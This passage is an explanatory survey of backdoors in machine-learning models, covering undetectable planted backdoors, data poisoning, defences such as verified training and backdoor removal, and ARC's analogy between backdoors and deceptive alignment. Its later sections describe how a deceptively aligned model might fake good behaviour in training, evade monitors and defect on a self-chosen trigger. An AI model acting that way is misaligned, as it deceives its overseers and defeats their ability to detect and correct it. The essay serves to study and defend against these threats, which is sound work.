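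The attacker obfuscates a circuit that computes a puncturable function with a one-bit answer to get f. After x′ is chosen at random, the attacker punctures the function's key at x′ and writes a second circuit. This circuit uses the punctured key on every input except x′, where it returns a stored bit that is the opposite of the correct answer. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f′.

The proof compares f and f′ with an intermediate circuit that uses the punctured key but stores the right answer at x′. This circuit computes the same function as f, so their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. It differs from f′ only in the stored bit. A defender who could tell whether that bit was right could use the punctured key to learn something about the function's answer at x′, which is infeasible by assumption. So an efficient defender can distinguish f from f′ at most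 negligibly better than chance, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game almost every time. A class of circuits that each take at most a million bits to describe has VC dimension d of at most about a million. A disagreement on one 256-bit input out of 2²⁵⁶ gives an ε of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so d × ε is about 10⁻⁷¹. Retraining and voting would therefore almost certainly reveal whether the circuit has been altered at x′, if anyone could carry them out.

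The theorem covers a worst case in which the attacker designs both the original circuit and the altered one, so it does not show that a firm could backdoor an ordinary trained network in the same way. A defender who had the original, unpunctured key could easily detect the backdoor by computing the correct output at x′ and comparing it with the circuit's output. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a talk about these results, concludes that a defender who could see how the model was constructed might avoid the problem.

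### Checking how the firm made the model

Verified training requires the firm to prove to the bank that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random draws, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant the Fourier and ReLU backdoors and the one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to guard against this. The bank can supply the random numbers itself, the firm can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol, which works if at least one server is honest.

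According to Liu and Sharma, methods that prove every training step in zero knowledge are usually too slow. One they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. Their own signed record requires much less computation, but its fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machines and signs the entries. They must assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program's behaviour, so the bank would be trusting the program instead of the firm.

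More basically, the bank has to know what correct training would be. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification suits a client who only needs computing power. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise may have no agreed algorithm to check the training against.

Even perfectly verified training can install a backdoor if an attacker has tampered with the data, for example by adding examples with a hidden pattern and labelling them with the answer the attacker wants. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from these labels. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples is an algorithm for learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover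 a good approximation. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will also fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule an instance of a cryptographically hard learning problem. The result depends on the defender having representative triggers with correct labels, perhaps from an earlier attack, and it doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to the one-input circuits, because there the attacker writes the function directly.

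### Altering the model or its inputs

If the bank already has a finished model, it might train it a little further to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a firm can prevent this by rebuilding the network in advance. With one extra layer and at most a constant-factor increase in size, any network can be made to compute the same function but never change under gradient descent. The rebuilt network is redundant enough that changing any one weight leaves its output the same. Gradient descent calculates each adjustment from the effect of changing one weight at a time, so every adjustment is zero. The bank would have good reason to be suspicious if it noticed that training had no effect, since training does change ordinary networks. It is an open question whether the Fourier and ReLU backdoors can survive further training without such a giveaway.

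Another defence leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to its inputs. The bank makes several noisy copies of each application and averages the classifier's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, including a backdoored one, these averages are nearly equal for two inputs that are close together compared with the noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 in every entry, and a trigger moves an application by a distance of 1. Noisy copies of the original and altered applications then have almost the same distribution, with a total variation distance of about 0.04, so the classifier's average approval rate can differ by at most 4 percentage points between them.

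This protection reduces accuracy. If an application has 10,000 entries, the same noise moves a typical copy a distance of about 1,000 from the original. The average remains reliable only if the right answer rarely changes over such distances. This assumption concerns loans and borrowers, not the classifier, and the bank can test it on past applications.

The bank also needs to know roughly how far triggers are from the original inputs, because a firm that knows the noise level can build a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that error-correcting codes would help the signature backdoor withstand noise. Noise averaging looks unpromising for the Fourier classifier. Shifts much shorter than the key can change its answers, so noise large enough to mask the key would probably mask the classifier's normal behavior too.

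*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness. A firm that cares about one application can corrupt the classifier's answers on the whole region around it. The noisy copies then land in the corrupted region, so the average of the classifier's answers on them is consistently wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the region contains only a tiny share of real applications.

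### Removing a backdoor that nobody has detected

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed methods that remove a backdoor without looking for it. They borrow an analogy from Or Zamir: people wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing clean hands does no harm.

The underlying idea is older than machine learning. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, which are 77 and 65 modulo 100. The user then asks it to add the results, which gives 42. The chance that at least one of the three calls fails is at most about 45 per cent. The user can therefore repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is very likely to be right, without knowing which inputs the program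 gets wrong.

To apply this idea to models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues first define successful removal. The defender can query the suspicious model and may have some correctly labelled examples. For each data distribution, there must be a fixed "canonical" distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspicious model. Whatever accurate model the firm delivers, the method must produce an accurate clean model whose distribution is almost the same as the canonical one. To be useful, the method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could just replace the old one.

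The defender can easily test the suspicious model's accuracy, so they do not have to trust the model. The security assumption is that the true labels follow a pattern simple enough for the method to exploit.

One theorem covers functions of n entries, each +1 or −1, when all inputs are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the entries. The theorem requires the true function to be close to one whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in size. If τ is 0.3 and the suspicious model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, each of the model's weights is within 0.1 of the true one. Parities that belong in the function then have weights of at least 0.2 in the model, and the others have weights of at most 0.1.

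An algorithm by Goldreich and Leonid Levin can find the heavy parities by querying the model. The true function determines which parities are on this list, and the firm cannot change the list without exceeding the permitted error. The defender then estimates the weights afresh from correctly labelled examples, using nothing from the suspicious model except the list.

This class includes decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of n. For inputs with 1,000 entries, a known method for learning such trees from random examples takes around 10³⁰ steps, and researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists. Removing a backdoor takes only polynomial time, but at this size the guarantee requires the suspicious model to be wrong on fewer than about one in 36 million inputs. Confirming that error rate would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

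The other theorems concern models that output a real number, such as a credit score. Their methods clean one answer at a time and assume the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. If the true scores are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the input in question, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through their scores to that input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The defender samples the points so that each one, considered by itself, is an ordinary random input, and the firm cannot have corrupted many such inputs without ruining the model's accuracy. Noise averaging fails against a corrupted neighbourhood because it queries only nearby points, whereas the points sampled here are usually far away.

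This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But extending the line magnifies errors by a factor on the order of n, and the firm can still control where the answer falls within that margin of error. If the noise in the true scores is benign, an improved version that uses some labelled examples reduces the factor to about n^(9/10) and prevents the firm from pushing the average answer up or down.

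For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. Errors can then grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, where n is the number of entries. With 100 entries and degree 3, the factor is about 700 million.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that removing a backdoor this way requires some structure in the correct answers. If those answers are completely random, querying the suspicious model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, so removal is as hard as learning from scratch. They leave open whether the method extends to broader kinds of function that are common in real data. There is currently no evidence that loan decisions or photographs satisfy the assumptions.

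In their setting, the attacker may choose the input but not the data distribution. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the data distribution and the original function, but the input is random. The goals also differ, because a defender who wins the game can work out what the original function would have answered, whereas removal gives an answer that is accurate on average and that the firm could not have influenced much.

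### What removal erases

Suppose a bank's data satisfy the assumptions of the theorem about parities, and the bank cleans its classifier. Cleaning produces almost the same distribution of classifiers whether the original was honest or backdoored, so even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing from the cleaned classifier about which kind the firm delivered. But if the original had a backdoor, the key holder can no longer use it, and will find this out when the next trigger fails.

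Comparing the old classifier with the new one will not help the bank. The bank can produce the new classifier efficiently from the old one and its own data, so any efficient comparison of the two is also an efficient test of the old one. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, all such tests fail. A comparison may be informative once somebody submits a trigger, because the two classifiers are then likely to disagree. But a single disagreement would prove little, since classifiers without backdoors also make mistakes.

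The cleaning method rebuilds the classifier from the features that every sufficiently accurate model must share. This removes a backdoor without identifying it, because a backdoor is not one of those features. It also removes innocent differences. If two honest firms deliver accurate classifiers that make mistakes on different rare applications, cleaning erases those differences too.

The bank can therefore know that its new classifier has no planted backdoor without ever learning whether the old one had one. While the bank keeps the old file, someone with enough computing power may still be able to find out from it. If the bank deletes every copy, it will need a confession, a surviving key or some other record to learn whether the firm cheated.

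## Could such hidden differences arise without anyone planting them?

Someone planted every backdoor described so far, by tampering with the random draws, writing the circuit or poisoning the training data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up backdoors because of a case in which nobody plants one. An AI system might work out what its training rewards and behave accordingly, then act against its users once it sees signs that it is no longer in training. ARC calls such a system deceptively aligned, a term from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and calls the signs defection triggers. A robustly aligned system keeps behaving well when it sees them.

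On typical training inputs the two systems behave almost identically, and on defection triggers they behave very differently. ARC therefore treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, with training in the attacker's place:

| Deceptive alignment | Backdoor |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |
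| Ordinary training | Attacker |

Deceptive alignment has no counterpart to a planted backdoor's key. A deceptively aligned model would detect its triggers without help, and there might be no one who could produce them on demand.

### Where the analogy is weak

An unconstrained attacker always wins the detection game, so the game has to restrict the attacker. ARC admits that any particular restriction may be unrealistic as a model of training. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a trigger for defection would depend on the model's own careful reasoning about whether it is still in training.

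To survive training, a deceptive model must defect on very few inputs. If a network with a billion parameters trained on about a billion examples and misbehaved on one in a million, it would do so about a thousand times, and training would correct it. Such rare defection is roughly the condition under which a defender with unlimited computing power can win the game. But the defence that retrains copies and takes a vote works because fresh copies rarely see a randomly drawn trigger. If ordinary training tends to produce deceptive models, the fresh copies may be deceptive too, and they could side with the original when it defects.

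ARC has a similar doubt about other methods that push a model towards more "normal" behaviour. Reasoning about how to reach a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than most, so these methods may favour the models developers fear.

The game's negative result, in which efficient defenders lose, is no easier to apply to models that nobody has tampered with. It needs an obfuscated function with a single altered answer, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC replies that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, because people still understand little of their inner workings. That is a reason for caution, but it proves much less than the formal result, because researchers may learn to understand today's networks, whereas an obfuscated program would defeat every efficient method.

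A developer who trains a model has an advantage over the bank in the earlier examples. The developer can watch the whole training process, while the bank receives a finished classifier from a firm that may be cheating. ARC suggests that a record of training might help the developer as the attacker's original key would help a defender in the obfuscated construction. It proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

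### Two ways to pass the same test

The same difficulty can arise within a single model, when it gives the same output on two inputs for different reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict that they will show the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano asks whether some efficient method can always tell two such mechanisms apart.

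The hardest case he could find comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. Primes pass for every a, and most other numbers soon fail. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a.

The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three numbers divide 560:

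560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So if one of the primes 3, 11 and 17 does not divide a, then a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by that prime, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are zero. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by each of the three primes, they also do on division by their product, 561. Therefore 561 passes the test for every a.

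The number 563 also passes for every a, because it is prime. Any number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition automatically, since its only prime divisor is itself. The number 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

The Miller–Rabin test tells the two apart by looking for square roots of 1. If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the factors. The test starts from a^(n−1) and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

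2⁵⁶⁰ → 1, 2²⁸⁰ → 1, 2¹⁴⁰ → 67

67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. This root also gives a factorization of 561, because 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

Christiano imagines a training process that has found the Fermat test but nothing better. Random trials would hardly ever expose the flaw, since there are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. A search could expose it quickly. If someone uses the test to look for a large prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the extreme case, a search for a "prime" above 17 that is a multiple of 17 can succeed only by returning a number such as 561. Likewise,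 if people use the camera model to search for actions after which the diamond will appear safe, and tampering is easier than guarding the vault, the search may select tampering.

### A predictor that does not know

Christiano remarks that such a model in some sense "doesn't know" whether the diamond is there, and could not answer honestly even if it wanted to. It would therefore not be hiding anything, but he still takes the case seriously because the model could still be a competent system that disempowers people without knowing that it does so. He also thinks "knowledge" is too vague a word to settle what counts as an alignment failure.

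The usual remedies would also fail if no efficient method of recognising tampering exists. Rewarding honest answers could not teach a model such a method, and interpretability could not reveal one. Interpretability can help when a method exists but training cannot reward its use.

Christiano estimated about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. In the claim's favour, it seems odd that a hidden structure could affect a computation's output without leaving a detectable trace, and he knew of no clear counterexample. The Fermat test came closest, but better tests for primes exist.

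Against the claim, Christiano pointed out that it covers every possible circuit, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Some computations also reveal that a structure exists without showing what it is. A primality test, for example, can establish that a number has factors without finding them. Even when a method of telling mechanisms apart exists, finding it may be harder than finding the original computation. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found tests, in the 1970s, that reliably catch Carmichael numbers, and he saw no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from the Fermat test.

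A candidate counterexample comes from cryptography. Let N be the product of two different odd primes, and let y be a number that neither prime divides. For each prime, y gets the sign +1 if it leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by that prime, and −1 otherwise. A fast algorithm computes the product of the two signs, called the Jacobi symbol, without using the primes. The product is +1 whether both signs are +1 or both are −1. For N = 21, the numbers 4 and 5 both give +1, but both signs are +1 for 4 and −1 for 5. For large N, there is no published efficient way to tell these cases apart without the primes. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali based an encryption scheme on this difficulty.

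Whether this example refutes the general claim depends on what counts as a mechanism. The fast algorithm never computes the two separate signs, so one could argue that a single mechanism produces both results. Christiano warned that counterexamples are hard to judge while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely. It is suggestive, though, that whoever chose the primes can tell the cases apart at once.

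Defection also may not involve a new mechanism. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed a model that always checks whether it could get away with harm. The check would return "no" throughout training. When it later returned "yes", a monitor watching for unfamiliar mechanisms might detect only a familiar one with a new result.

Christiano's fallback plans include making the cameras so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident. A system would then have to aim at tampering, and the part that did so might have to distinguish tampering from honest guarding. If so, the system would contain a difference that an examiner could look for. He considers this step hard to establish, because a system that proposes successful plans might not distinguish the two either.

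### From comparing mechanisms to watching training

ARC has since concentrated on explaining what networks do, which it hopes will also help with the original question. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns part of this idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending that way. In a typical random circuit, then, about a thousand of these inputs should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the inputs, the chance of there being none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

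ARC conjectures that every circuit with this extremely improbable property has a short piece of advice that explains why it has the property. More exactly, the conjecture is that some efficient checker accepts suitable advice for every circuit with the property, but accepts no advice at all for 99 per cent of random circuits.

Even if this is true, people may not be able to find the advice. For example, the key to the Fourier backdoor is a short explanation that is easy to check but infeasible to find if the hardness assumption holds.

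ARC therefore wants to build the explanation while the network is training. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every training algorithm has a companion algorithm that uses the same random choices, takes longer by at most a constant factor, and produces an explanation of the finished network. An estimator would then use the explanation to predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

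The estimator is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, so it has to rely on knowledge of the network's structure instead. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. An estimator that knew the failures were independent could measure each probability separately, with roughly three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to use similar reasoning to detect rare defections that no test has triggered.

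The older idea of telling mechanisms apart has made less progress. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The post also explains that ARC wants to watch training because studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if they could conceal a network's algorithm as well as an obfuscated program does.

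In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that such explanations would reliably cover deception. An explanation with limited capacity has to leave things out, and it could easily omit a hidden plan that doesn't affect performance in training. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer expects to have to choose what to leave out. It now aims for a single explanation, about as large as the network itself, that accounts for all the structure the network has learned. Only facts about the outside world would have to come from observation.

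That answers the objection by making the task much more ambitious. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he thinks every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete.

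### What labels can teach a network

Data poisoning is somewhere between planting a backdoor and getting one by accident, because the attacker tampers only with the data and ordinary training then produces the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem of October 2026 is therefore the result on hidden triggers closest to ordinary training.

In Kaneko's setting, the attacker has a secret rule for recognising triggers. The rule may influence training only through the labels on a sample S of inputs, which record whether each one is a trigger. The starting weights, the network's layout and the random choices must not depend on the rule. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the attacker's chosen output on input x, and 0 otherwise. The proof defines

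h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h, the defender trains a model on the labelled sample, runs it on x and checks whether the model gives the attacker's output. If the attacker's procedure works, h is a good approximation of the secret rule. Suppose half of all inputs are triggers, and the trained model responds to 95 per cent of them but also to 2 per cent of the other inputs. Then h is wrong on 3.5 per cent of inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can therefore match the attacker, and both fail if the rule is too hard to learn.

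A secret key does not help the attacker. The defender can read a key that is part of the input. A key in the weights got there through the labels, and the defender can repeat that process. This argument does not apply to the signature backdoor, which enters through a direct change to the model, or to the Fourier backdoor, which enters through the model's random draws.

In Kaneko's main test on four language models, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and checked whether the remainder on division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version only one secret position counted. In the hard version all 16 weights were random. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the scores on new inputs were:

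| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position counts | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions count | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Since half of the inputs were triggers, 50 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing. In the hard version, the attacker's models still got 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples right, so they had memorised them without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to be secure by cryptographic standards, so the experiment is better evidence that gradient descent fails to learn the rule than that no algorithm could.

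A second experiment examined how hard it is to obtain the labelled triggers that the theorem assumes. The backdoor activated when the input contained all of its secret strings, of which there were up to ten. Kaneko compared a defender who had correct labels with one who had only the backdoored model and used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. With one or two strings, both did equally well. With three to eight, the defender using Piccolo typically needed about three times as many examples as the other. With ten, most of its runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy using 10,000 examples. Even this defender knew that there was a backdoor and which output to look for, so the experiment did not test whether a defender could detect a backdoor.

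### Goals that nobody labelled

A developer trains an assistant by rewarding good answers, not by marking inputs on which it should defect, so a deceptive goal would be a by-product of training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two ways this might happen. A model might come to pursue reward and respond to penalties by trying harder to avoid detection. Or it might drift into an ambitious long-term goal and start to look better aligned than before, because doing well in every evaluation would help get it widely deployed, which would serve that goal. Training would then reinforce the change instead of correcting it.

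Kaneko's lemma offers little protection here. Without an example of defection, the defender has no labelled triggers to learn from. Repeating the training would produce another assistant, which might or might not be deceptive, but not a rule for predicting when the first one will defect.

Given the lemma, ordinary training is very unlikely to accidentally produce anything like a signature check with a random secret key, because such a rule is too hard to learn from examples.

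But a capable model need not learn its trigger from examples, because it could use any check it already knows how to carry out. For example, a model might behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of a published 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. The model could verify the factors with one multiplication, but no feasible amount of behavioural testing would include them. Nobody would have planted this trigger, and nobody would hold a key to it. A change of date or a piece of news would be a much weaker trigger, because developers can fake those.

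Like the signature backdoor, the check in such a model would be hidden from people who can only query the model, but nothing in the example prevents a researcher from finding it in the weights. Hiding a difference from someone who can read the weights would require a stronger obstacle, and the existing proofs don't provide one for ordinary training. The proofs for the Fourier and ReLU backdoors rely on a firm tampering with the random draws, which an honest developer doesn't do.

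The definition of undetectability would also need to change, because it compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one, and here there is only one procedure. One could divide the models it might produce into those that would defect on some realistic input and those that would not, then ask whether any efficient test can tell the two groups apart. The theorems about planted backdoors don't cover this case. To prove that the groups are indistinguishable, someone would have to show that any efficient test separating them could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

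Hidden structure can arise without anyone planting it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's honest networks contain collisions, for example, but nearly all networks of that kind do, so the collisions do not distinguish a trustworthy honest network from a dangerous one. A naturally formed goal would be a hidden difference only if some models had it, others did not, and detecting it was infeasible.

The developer's best advantage is still the record of training. The developer can save the weights at each step, repeat the run with different data, and look for the point where the model's reasoning changes. This helps only if the developer can recognise a deceptive goal in the record. ARC hopes that explanations built up during training will make that possible, but it acknowledges in its 2026 post that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying a network's structure and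 using it in this way.

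## What follows if the hardness assumption turns out to be false?

Most guarantees for these backdoors assume that certain problems are hard, which no one has proved. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several cryptographic problems, which makes it more pressing to ask what would happen if such an assumption were false.

### Which backdoor needs which assumption

Cryptographers call one assumption stronger than another if it implies the other, and a stronger assumption is riskier. The weakest assumption here is that one-way functions exist. Almost any problem that is hard on random instances can be used to build one, including planted clique and Sparse PCA, as Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) note in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. The lattice problems can be used too. If one-way functions did not exist, all these problems would be easy. But an efficient algorithm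 for lattice problems might leave planted clique as hard as before, because nobody knows how to derive either assumption from the other.

| Backdoor | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One-way functions exist | Anyone with the weights can make triggers |
| ReLU networks, pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | No proof that the weights hide the backdoor |
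| Fourier network | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | No proof that the weights hide the backdoor |
| Planted vector z | None for hiding, lattice problems for the key's power | Tampering stays hidden, but the key may lose its advantage |
| Obfuscated network | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist | No proof that the weights hide the backdoor |

Hiding a backdoor from an examiner who can only submit queries requires no hardness assumption. Each guess at a random 128-bit password succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, however easy every mathematical problem turns out to be. Goldwasser and colleagues need one-way functions for their further guarantees, which stop people who have read the weights or seen some triggers from making new triggers. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that AI might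 break. The guarantees could survive such a break because cryptographers can build the signatures they rely on from any one-way function, whereas public-key encryption seems to require more mathematical structure.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* plants a vector z in a model. The distributions of honest and planted models are statistically close even if the hardness assumption is false. But an efficient method of finding collisions would work on both kinds of model. The key would then give its holder no special power, and a trainer could no longer use it to prove authorship.

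The bank wouldn't automatically have a detector if a hardness assumption turned out to be false. For example, if someone solved planted clique, the main evidence that Sparse PCA is hard would disappear, but Sparse PCA might still be hard, and the ReLU backdoor might still be hidden.

Obfuscation has no clear place in the ranking. If every problem with easily checked solutions were easy to solve, one-way functions would not exist, but anyone could still obfuscate a program by replacing it with the first of the shortest programs that compute the same function. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume both obfuscation and one-way functions.

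It would also take a much smaller advance to refute the planted clique assumption than the lattice one. With 1,000 points, a search through all sets of 20, of which there are about 3 × 10⁴¹, would reveal any planted clique of that size or larger, because chance alone almost never links 20 points to one another. In general, the number of sets to search grows roughly as n^(2 log₂ n). That is faster than any polynomial but far slower than the running time of the best known attacks on general lattices, which grows exponentially or nearly so.

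### In the limit and at one size

The theorems hold for all sufficiently large models, but a bank has one model of one size. An assumption can fail in the limit without affecting any real system, or hold in the limit while a real system becomes insecure, and both happened in 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that certain logical puzzles with n yes-or-no variables take exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026 with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time on large enough puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm saves any work. Even the version with the lower threshold tries every possibility on puzzles with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the refutation makes no difference to any puzzle that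 a computer could store.

The attack on HAWK left the limit unaffected but showed that HAWK's keys were too short. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is roughly the problem of recognising when one lattice is a rotated copy of another. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

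The attack still takes exponential time, but for the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Users would have to double the size of HAWK's keys to restore the intended security, which would remove much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it.

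The backdoor theorems leave a similar gap, because a reduction can be very inefficient. Suppose a proof turns a detector that runs for a day into a lattice algorithm that runs for a million years. If the slowdown is polynomial, the proof still holds in the limit. But at a given size, such a detector could exist without contradicting anything cryptographers believe, because the lattice algorithm might be no faster than the ones they already have. A firm that wanted to hide a backdoor in a real network would have to choose the network's size by looking at the best known attacks, as HAWK's designers did.

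### What quantum computers change

A large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms. If the signature backdoor relied on the hardness of either problem, anyone with the weights and such a machine could forge triggers. The firm could prevent this by choosing a signature scheme that resists quantum attacks. Brute-force search would speed up much less. A quantum computer could search the 2¹²⁸ seeds of a pseudorandom generator in about 2⁶⁴ steps, and doubling the seed length would cancel that gain.

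The proof that the Fourier backdoor is undetectable has to assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, even if the examiner has only an ordinary computer. If someone discovered an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems, the proof would fail even before anyone built a machine to run the algorithm.

Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for planted clique. Obfuscation is more vulnerable to quantum attack, because the methods with the best-understood foundations use elliptic-curve pairings, which a quantum computer could break. A firm worried about examiners with quantum computers would have to use newer, less tested methods.

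### How the assumptions fared in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published work gives an efficient algorithm for any of the problems that the backdoor proofs assume are hard, though some results have come fairly close.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, which have a repeating algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. It grows far more slowly than anyone expected. But the US standards that use module lattices keep n at 256, and the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*,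 advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

The Fourier backdoor is safe from this attack for a different reason. Its proof assumes only that no efficient quantum algorithm works on every lattice, including those with no special structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

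*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) is closer to the relevant problems. ChatGPT wrote it, prompted by Smart. It takes the method behind OpenAI's refutation and applies it to structured versions of Learning With Errors, a standard lattice-based problem, then extends the attack to the unstructured version. In the simplest structured case, the exponent of the running time grows like n/√log n instead of n. For n = 1,000,000, that divides the exponent by about four, ignoring constant factors. This is still very far from polynomial time, and the attack would beat ordinary ones only at astronomical problem sizes.

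The planted clique conjecture has also held up. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) showed how to detect a clique of about 0.33√n points in roughly n^2.37 steps, where earlier methods needed about n³. But they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n, the case the conjecture concerns.

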